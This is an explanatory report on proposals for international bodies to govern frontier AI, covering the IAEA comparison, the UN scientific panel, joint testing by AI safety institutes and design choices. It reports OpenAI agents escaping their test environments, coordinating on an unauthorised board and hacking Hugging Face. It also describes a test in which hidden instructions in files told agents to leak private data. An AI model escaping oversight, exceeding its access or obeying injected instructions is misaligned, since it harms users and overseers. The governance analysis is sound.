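# International coordination bodies for frontier AI: proposals, national leadership and democratic values

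## What these bodies are meant to solve

An international coordination body for frontier AI is a standing organisation, forum or network through which states, and sometimes companies, align their rules on the most capable AI systems. Researchers, AI companies and governments have proposed such bodies since 2023. The proposals range from a report-writing panel of scientists to an agency with inspectors and the power to hold back a product. Several looser arrangements now exist, but as of December 2026 no international body has the authority to inspect a frontier AI developer.

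The best-known comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need "something like an IAEA". Their agency would regulate projects above a threshold of compute or capability, including those of OpenAI and its rivals. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would be exempt. The three expected companies to adopt some of the rules voluntarily before governments imposed them. They argued against trying to stop development altogether, which they thought would take something like worldwide surveillance and might fail even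 then.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A rule that lists particular products soon covers the wrong ones, because newer systems overtake them. The same general-purpose model can write software, explain a contract and help with chemistry, so a regulator cannot tell the harmless uses from the dangerous ones by looking at the product.

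Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in operations, the individual calculations in a training run. It appeals to rule-makers because large training runs need data centres, electricity and specialised hardware, which outsiders can count more easily than ideas. It is also concentrated in few places. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. A compute limit will therefore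 let through increasingly capable models unless regulators update it.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models, whatever its official name. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets access to models through agreements with the companies that develop them. According to Tanner and colleagues, it announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had reached similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

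In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in repeated rounds. If each round made the next one shorter, capability could rise faster than governments can negotiate, and a small lead could become a large one. Researchers disagree about whether the rounds would speed up. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings around a September 2026 UN Security Council briefing that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control.

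### Why national rules may not be enough

People use AI products across borders, and accidents or misuse in one country can cause harm in another. Ho and colleagues argue that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it.

In 2023 this was mostly a forecast, but actual cases occurred in the summer of 2026. Joris de Mooij describes them in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their testing environments. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian officials have little say over how OpenAI,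 which is based in San Francisco, tests its agents.

These incidents are far less serious than the catastrophes most proposals are meant to prevent. Australia can also raise a data breach directly with OpenAI or the US government. The cases are therefore good evidence that harm crosses borders, but weaker evidence that handling it requires a new organisation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, is among those who make the larger claim. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he told the September meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, and named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems.

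The other half of the problem is that acting first puts a country at a disadvantage. If a government makes its own developers test for longer or train smaller models, other countries share any safety benefit, but the delay falls on its own companies, and a rival that carries on as before gains ground. Companies face the same problem with each other. Each might prefer everybody to slow down, but still refuse to slow down alone. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical rewards of AI to make states reluctant to regulate adequately, and they point out that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness.

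Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to get around this in September 2026 by asking the leading companies to slow down together. Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026) lists the parts of the plan: permanent independent evaluators inside the major companies, shared safety standards across the industry, and international cooperation on AI risks. The evaluators matter as much as the slowdown, because a company that holds back will want to know that its competitors are doing the same and has no reason to take their word for it. Checking that another party is keeping an agreement, without having to trust it, is called verification.

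How much a developer loses by holding back depends on how close its rivals are, since one with a long lead can delay somewhat and stay ahead. A government can also accept that AI carries risks and still reject an international body as the remedy. The US position at the UN in September 2026 was that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in the words of the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

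Safety is only one of the aims people have for such a body. Ho and colleagues add that inconsistent national rules can make developers unwilling to export their technology, and that countries without enough computing power, internet access or trained people may miss the benefits of AI. These aims can conflict, because spreading access to powerful models is nearly the opposite of keeping dangerous models out of circulation.

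### Two meanings of national leadership

A politician who wants a country to "lead on AI" may mean that it should have more capable AI systems than any other country. The United States is the obvious example, given its share of the world's large AI supercomputers, although that share reflects its capacity to build good systems rather than their quality.

The same politician may mean that the country should lead the writing of international rules. China has been trying to do this through the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that 29 countries had signed the treaty to establish it. China did this with about a fifth of the American share of large-scale compute, while the United States, which is ahead, told the UN it did not want global governance at all. A country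 that leads in capability therefore does not necessarily lead in rule-making. The two are still related, because a body without the country that has most of the frontier developers has few of them to regulate.

### What each kind of agreement binds

News reports use "agreement", "accord" and "pact" loosely, and the obligations behind those words differ a great deal.

A technical standard describes how to do something, such as testing a model or keeping records of what it does. Companies follow it because customers or regulators ask them to, but it has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it. Tanner and colleagues mention that in the summer of 2026 the European standards committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 approved its first standard in support of the EU's AI Act.

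A political declaration states governments' shared intention without legally binding them, though a government that ignores its own signature risks embarrassment. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative with Norway's prime minister, is one such declaration. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission support it. They want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body, but the declaration itself does not require developers to test their models.

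A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to behave in a certain way, which it can usually abandon when it likes. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, sharply criticizes the accord, saying that it is only "morally binding", that the companies' own boards oversee the audits, and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

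Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that join it, usually after they ratify it at home. It does not normally bind companies until a government turns it into domestic law. A treaty that creates an organisation may also require little of its members beyond membership. WAICO rests on a treaty, but participants in the Brookings dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw it more as an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments.

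Some arrangements fit none of these types neatly. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents in separate government statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese government writes "AI". The arrangement is closest in legal weight to a political declaration, but its two signatories are more important than most.

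### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent public appeal for binding limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began on 22 September 2025, according to the OECD. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced it at the UN. Its signatories ask governments to agree on red lines and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They use "red line" to mean an international ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances.

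More than 200 people signed at the start, and the campaign now counts over 300, along with more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior Chinese figures such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted.

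The organisers offer two main arguments. Their press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), argues that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. The organisers also argue that a short list of prohibitions is the least that rival governments could all accept, because even rivals want to avoid disasters that would reach them too.

But the call leaves the list open. The organisers give examples, including bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, on using AI for mass surveillance, and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. They endorse none in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the text easier to sign but postponed the hardest part of the work. The organisers point out that the United States and China have already agreed on the nuclear principle, and that all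 193 UNESCO member states have adopted the one on surveillance. Neither agreement came with inspectors or penalties, which suggests that governments can agree on some of the wording and that the difficulty lies in the enforcement the call demands.

Journalists doubted from the start that governments would agree on red lines. Transformer expected American opposition to block concrete action, and quoted the Trump administration's complaint that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) judged it unlikely that either the United States or China would slow down to enact them. As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, no such agreement exists.

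### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 22 May 2023: OpenAI's leaders call for "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects.
- July 2023: Ho and colleagues sort the possible institutions into four models, one of which would set international safety standards and might monitor compliance.
- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
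- 11 March 2024: Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety publish IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).
- 21–22 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, leading AI companies promise to define the level of risk at which they would hold a model back.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign the closing declaration.
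- July 2025: Li Qiang proposes WAICO at a conference in Shanghai.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 22 September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines begins.
- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with a nonbinding declaration.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs an order for a voluntary scheme that gives the US government up to 30 days' access to new frontier models before release.
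- 15–17 June 2026: Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discuss AI with company executives over a working lunch at Évian.
- 6–7 July 2026: The UN Global Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva.
- Mid-July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the WAICO treaty.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei asks the leading AI companies to slow down together.
- 21 September 2026: Finland and Norway publish their call for control of frontier AI.
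- 23 September 2026: The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.
- 25–26 September 2026: After a summit in Washington, the United States and China announce their incident channel and, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports, schedule a dialogue on AI for November.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies sign the White House accord.
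- 9 November 2026: Governments, researchers and companies pledge in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.

### The decisions a designer faces

The order below is a practical one, since nobody can settle who should vote in a body, for instance, before settling what it does.

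| Decision | What the designer has to settle | Where it has already come up |
|---|---|---|
| What the body does | Whether it reports on evidence, sets standards, tests models, inspects developers or restricts them | OpenAI's 2023 proposal combined inspection, audits and limits on deployment |
| Whether one country leads | Whether a lead in capability, or control over rule-making, helps or hinders an agreement | The United States is ahead in compute; China initiated WAICO |
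| What "democratic values" may decide | Whether being a democracy should determine who leads, who joins or who gets access | The Trump administration supports cooperation among "likeminded nations" |
| Who belongs and who votes | Whether to include every state or only some, and what place to give companies | Two states in the US–China channel, 29 signatories of the WAICO treaty, 193 states in the UN Global Dialogue |
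| What it limits and how others check | Which thresholds apply, and what verification can detect | The Red Lines signatories want limits that are "clear and verifiable" |
| Why states would join, comply and stay | Which benefits, penalties or conditions on access make membership worth the cost | The White House accord has no public authority that can impose sanctions |
| How an agreement could come about | Whether to begin with the two leading powers, a coalition of smaller states or the UN | Governments tried all three routes in September 2026 |

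## Choosing what the body should do

The designer of an international AI body has to choose its function first, because the staff, access to developers and legal powers it needs all depend on that choice. A body that writes reports can start within months using volunteers, while one that inspects AI companies needs a treaty, national laws to back it and engineers whom those companies also want to hire. Six functions recur in proposals: assessing the science, setting standards, certifying or inspecting, running joint research, responding to emergencies and distributing benefits. Existing bodies have made the most progress on assessing the science.

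### Six functions and their precedents

The usual model for a body that assesses the science is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments nominate scientists, who summarise what the published literature supports. The IPCC does no research of its own. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Government representatives then go through the summary line by line with the scientists, and any change has to agree with the underlying report. Having approved the text, governments find it hard to disown.

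An AI version would need a small secretariat and experts willing to give their time, but no legal power over companies. Its weak point is the literature, because much of the evidence on frontier AI is held by the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. Ho and colleagues also warn that choosing members to represent every region can make it harder to reach agreement on such a contested subject.

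Setting standards takes technical committees and time. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts safety standards for air travel, which member states write into national law. It then audits the governments rather than the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members agree on recommendations, review one another's laws and publish the names of countries that fall short. Many states outside FATF follow its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

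Neither organisation has to inspect private companies, because national regulators do that. A standards body for AI would depend on national regulators who can assess a frontier model. Most countries, including many advanced economies, do not have such regulators, according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Standards are also slow to write. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier states could deal with urgent risks first and seek wider consensus later.

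People usually cite the IAEA as the model for inspection, but its powers are narrower than many AI proposals assume. States declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors count it, take samples, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. If a state breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, and governments then decide on any punishment. The IAEA cannot license reactors or shut them down, which is the job of national regulators. OpenAI's 2023 proposal goes well beyond this by letting an agency restrict how widely a company deploys a model.

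An AI inspectorate would need people who can test a model and read its training records. They would need access to the model, the data centre and the developer's staff. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the access a customer has is not enough to answer many safety questions. A treaty would have to create the right to inspect. Domestic law would have to make companies admit inspectors, and it would have to protect the secrets that inspectors learn. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, list a cost of £100 million until 2030 for the British institute alone, which has no such powers.

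Monitoring can take milder forms. Under the Paris climate agreement, states report on themselves, while ICAO and FATF check governments' rules and sometimes their enforcement. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to be harder to reach the more intrusive the monitoring is.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the standard example of joint research. Its member governments share the cost of accelerators that would be too expensive for most of them alone, and physicists from many countries use the machines. CERN regulates nobody, and an AI counterpart would also need few legal powers, but it would need computing power, engineers and contracts with leading developers for access to their models. It would start from a weaker position than CERN, which has machines that nobody else has, because AI companies already own the best equipment and employ many of the researchers.

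Ho and colleagues worry that such a laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence what gets built. Developers may also refuse access to their models, since a visiting researcher could copy one or learn how to reproduce it. Some work avoids this problem, because researchers can design tests through an ordinary interface and can often study the inner workings of an older model instead.

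The AI debate has no standard precedent for an emergency response body. The closest is probably the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the International Health Regulations, a government that identifies a possible international health emergency has 24 hours to notify the WHO, which can declare an emergency and recommend measures. The WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or make a government follow its advice. A similar body for AI would need staff on duty day and night, experts who can tell an incident from a false alarm, and current contacts at every large developer. Someone would need a legal duty to report incidents to it. Governments would also have to decide beforehand what it may do once notified, because an emergency would leave too little time to negotiate a mandate.

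Ideas for distributing AI's benefits come mostly from public health. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, negotiates bulk contracts with manufacturers for vaccination programmes in low-income countries. Ho and colleagues imagine a similar partnership that buys or commissions AI for countries the market serves badly. It would need money, skilled buyers and people who know the recipient countries. It could influence developers only through its contracts.

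A general-purpose model that can find and fix weaknesses in a hospital's software can also find them for an attacker. The IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve for countries whose supply of reactor fuel fails, avoids this problem by holding uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb. There is no equally dependable way to make a powerful model harmless while keeping it useful. The UN panel also found that countries need data, skills and institutions to benefit much from AI, so access alone may do little for them.

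### Four models, or seven

Ho and colleagues group these functions into four possible organisations. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and help countries apply them, and might also monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, and an AI Safety Project would do technical safety research.

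Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed proposals for international AI institutions in the same year and identified seven models. The two schemes overlap as follows.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Nearest arrangement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | UN scientific panel; International AI Safety Report |
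| Build political agreement | No separate model | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | UN Global Dialogue; AI summits |
| Set standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | Shared testing methods in the network of AI safety institutes |
| Certify or inspect | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | No international body |
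| Run joint research | AI Safety Project | International joint research | The same network's joint tests, on a small scale |
| Respond to emergencies | No separate model | Stabilisation and emergency response | US–China incident channel |
| Distribute benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | Global Fund on AI, proposed by the UN Secretary-General |

The main disagreement is over whether the people who write the rules should also check compliance. Ho and colleagues put both jobs in one organisation, though they treat monitoring as optional. Separating the jobs has a practical advantage because companies and governments share information more freely with a committee that wants their advice than with one that may later report them. A government that refuses inspectors might also still join a standards body. But with separate bodies, what inspectors learn takes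 longer to reach the people who write the standards.

Emergency response is the clearest gap in the four-model scheme. Ho and colleagues said their list was not exhaustive, and in 2023 an AI emergency was still hypothetical. After the incidents of summer 2026, anyone designing an international body has less reason to leave emergency response out.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

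The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel issues an annual report and shorter briefs. Its 40 members come from all five UN regional groups, with two each from the United States and China, and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa are the co-chairs. The mandate excludes military AI, and the panel interprets this exclusion as also covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain.

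The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its findings about evidence are the most useful for anyone designing an institution. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found little evidence of how well they work. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the next annual report will inform the second UN Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

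The panel does not recommend policy. Like the IPCC, it aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive", which allows governments that want opposite things to accept the same report. In practice, its members come close to recommending policy when they call a UN platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggest that national AI safety institutes may help countries build capacity. Both co-chairs have backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, so the panel's restraint comes from its mandate, not from a lack of policy views among its leaders.

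Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's attempt at neutrality is itself political. The panel defines AI systems without mentioning the people who develop and train them, and Salvaggio expects policymakers who rely on that definition to lose sight of who is accountable. This criticism of the definition is fair, although elsewhere the panel is blunt about how few companies control frontier AI.

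A more serious dispute concerns the panel's independence. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Critics disagreed in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, and compared the panel with other scientific committees. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's interests in a searchable database. The WHO discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential declarations. The critics want the UN panel to itemise each member's interests.

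In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. In its own account of its independence, the panel says that each member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The report also names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The promise addresses direct pressure but doesn't disclose members' financial interests, which the critics are asking about. Publishing those interests would take little effort, and a new body could require it from the start.

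Governments also put pressure on scientific panels. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, while China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the panel's work. Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He writes that panels lose their authority when they fail to balance these needs.

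The International AI Safety Report does a similar job outside the UN. It grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit, is chaired by Bengio, and focuses on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Independent experts write it, advised by a panel that includes government nominees. According to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), the report makes no specific policy recommendations either. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition as evidence. With two such assessments already running under the same chair, a third would add little unless it had access to evidence that the others lack.

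### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members dropped "safety" from the name and chose the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They now describe their purpose as improving the science of evaluation.

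The members have published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A second exercise, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names Singapore, Japan and the UK as the leaders of that exercise. Nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents in July 2025.

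*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on that last exercise. In the part that Singapore led, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, testers gave two unnamed models tasks in nine languages and simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the harmful task or ignored the hidden instruction. Two other models graded the results, and people checked the grades.

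The larger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller one about 23%. Some pass rates had reached about 99% in the earlier test, which used conversations. The comparison overstates the danger somewhat, because testers also failed agents for refusing a harmless task and, in some cases, for lacking the skill to finish one. Each model attempted only 156 tasks per language, and each task only once. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes their behaviour a poorer guide to how they would act outside a simulation.

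The reliability of the graders matters more to a future inspectorate, which could test far more models if software did the grading. The AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One judge passed an agent that had been asked to move money out of stolen accounts, because it classed the request as harmless. These results suggest that people would still have to check a good share of the grading.

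Member institutes had different roles in the exercises. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, but the documents do not show it running a model in any exercise. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth does not explain the difference. Nor do they show whether either country wanted a larger role. A country that helps to write a test but cannot run it still depends on another government to learn the result. To avoid this, a founding agreement could guarantee each member direct access to the models.

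Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after the July 2025 exercise. Since then, the main product of the network (NAAIMES) has been guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which explains how outside evaluators should choose and run existing automated tests of what a model can do. It leaves out the areas an inspector would care about most: agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), members plan to give agents particular attention next.

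The network has no power over developers, and not all its members want it to have any. The American institute, CAISI, intends to use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement, according to its parent agency (NIST, 2026). Even so, it has institutes that have already run tests together, and any later certification scheme would need such institutes.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

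Proposals for inspectors and control over chips borrow heavily from nuclear governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is strongest on strategy. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. States have reason to race to develop both, even though they also have reason to fear such a race. The supply chains are similar too. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, a frontier model needs large numbers of advanced chips, and few countries can produce either.

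The comparison with the IAEA fails in the details that inspectors rely on. Instruments can detect the radiation from uranium, but chips emit no such signal. A thief can copy a trained model as a file, which is impossible with nuclear material. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI and release new systems faster than international organisations usually make decisions. The bombing of Hiroshima gave governments a shared picture of the nuclear danger, but they have no shared picture of the danger from AI. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules. Many of the scholars Hatz reviews conclude against copying any single existing organisation, and some expect several overlapping bodies instead.

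Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. One such warning is the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which on one account the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve the US lead. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker one of an "IAEA for AI", since many of the lessons are about what would not work. Hatz's sample also leans towards scholars who already found the comparison worth making, because it leaves out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in some depth.

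Hatz describes a study by Ding that is relevant to joint research. It examined American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that more complex safety technology required more trust between the two sides, because explaining it meant exposing sensitive information. Rival AI powers could probably share a simple test procedure long before a method that requires looking inside each other's models.

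### A worked case: AI does most of a lab's research

Suppose a leading AI company tells its government, and then the public, that AI systems now do most of the research on their own successors. Nothing has leaked, nobody is hurt, and the company may not have broken any rule. But the claim describes the beginning of recursive self-improvement, and other companies and governments have a reason to hurry before they know whether it is true.

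A scientific panel could publish what researchers already knew. The UN panel's July report, for instance, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel could not check the company's claim because it has no right to see the records. The United Nations calls the panel an "early-warning system", but its response to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents took about two months, although that was quick and substantial by UN standards. The panel released its assessment on 21 September, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its members concluded that an agent with a misaligned goal had the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, and that stopping the incident did not show people could reliably control such agents.

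A standards body could help that week only if it had finished its work earlier. "Most of the research" might mean lines of code, experiments run or ideas for new experiments, and the answer could depend on which is measured. If governments already had an agreed definition and reporting form, they could ask every other developer the same question by Friday. If not, the committee could start a new project, but the company might well release its next model before the standard was ready.

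Inspectors could do the most to establish the facts. A treaty could let them check computing records to see which experiments a person had started, interview researchers and test the systems the company uses internally. If they confirmed the claim, they could do nothing more unless governments had already agreed what should follow. No such inspectors exist today. For American companies, CAISI comes closest, through its pre-release testing agreements. But a company can use a system for its own research without ever releasing it, and CAISI cannot insist on seeing that system because it depends on the developer's goodwill.

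Researchers at a joint laboratory could try to repeat part of the company's work with the models they had, and study whether people could still check what the AI produced. A week is long enough for a first experiment but probably too short for a reliable answer, particularly if the laboratory's models are a generation older than the company's.

A body that distributes benefits could do little by Friday except decide whether to suspend new transfers of powerful models. Its influence would come from earlier work. One of Ho and colleagues' more speculative ideas is that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind. A government that already had secure access through such a coalition might react less hastily to Monday's news.

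An emergency body could call other governments and developers the same evening, share what it knew, and ask the company for temporary precautions, such as tighter security around the model and human approval for each new training run. But someone would first have to decide that this was an emergency. The US–China channel is for AI incidents, and a research milestone may not count as one. A designer who wants such milestones reported within the first week has to name them in the duty to report, so that it applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

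## Deciding whether one country should lead

A new body needs someone to call its first meeting, host its staff and draft its rules. In 2026 OpenAI proposed that the United States do this, while China founded its own organisation. Anthropic focused more on leadership in capability, arguing that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI while governments work out how to slow development. Someone designing a coordination body can accept either claim without the other.

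### OpenAI's American-led forum

On 13 May 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to create a US-led global governance body that included China (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). His model was the IAEA, to which China belongs. The first step would be to connect CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes.

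OpenAI's plan of 8 June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), does not mention a leading country. It describes an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI efforts and could slow frontier development if safety work fell behind. Altman and Pachocki also write that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher, and that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They think they need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, but automating AI research is also the development most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

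Altman returned to American leadership in a Financial Times article on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main passage. The forum would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman also wanted it to govern the AI companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race. He also argued that no single country should dominate AI. Whether an American-led forum is compatible with that depends on what the United States could decide alone. It would not dominate much if it chaired the forum with one vote among many, but it would if an American agency decided who received the models.

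By August, OpenAI was combining the two kinds of leadership. Its *Keeping America out in front on AI* urges Congress to pass national AI standards, partly so that the United States can lead "not just in AI, but in creating global standards". The document describes China as America's biggest strategic competitor, whereas Lehane's remarks present China as a prospective member.

The most detailed version came on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports that the company wanted CAISI and national industry bodies to run the standard-setting, together with AI safety institutes in ten other countries. The list includes India and Kenya but not China. The standards would cover three subjects:

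- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company
- which automated research should trigger immediate review by a person
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*) that the incident standards should cover failures during testing as well as in the outside world. That would include the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. But governments would decide whether to adopt any of the standards, and OpenAI said the standards would not be licences or mandatory review.

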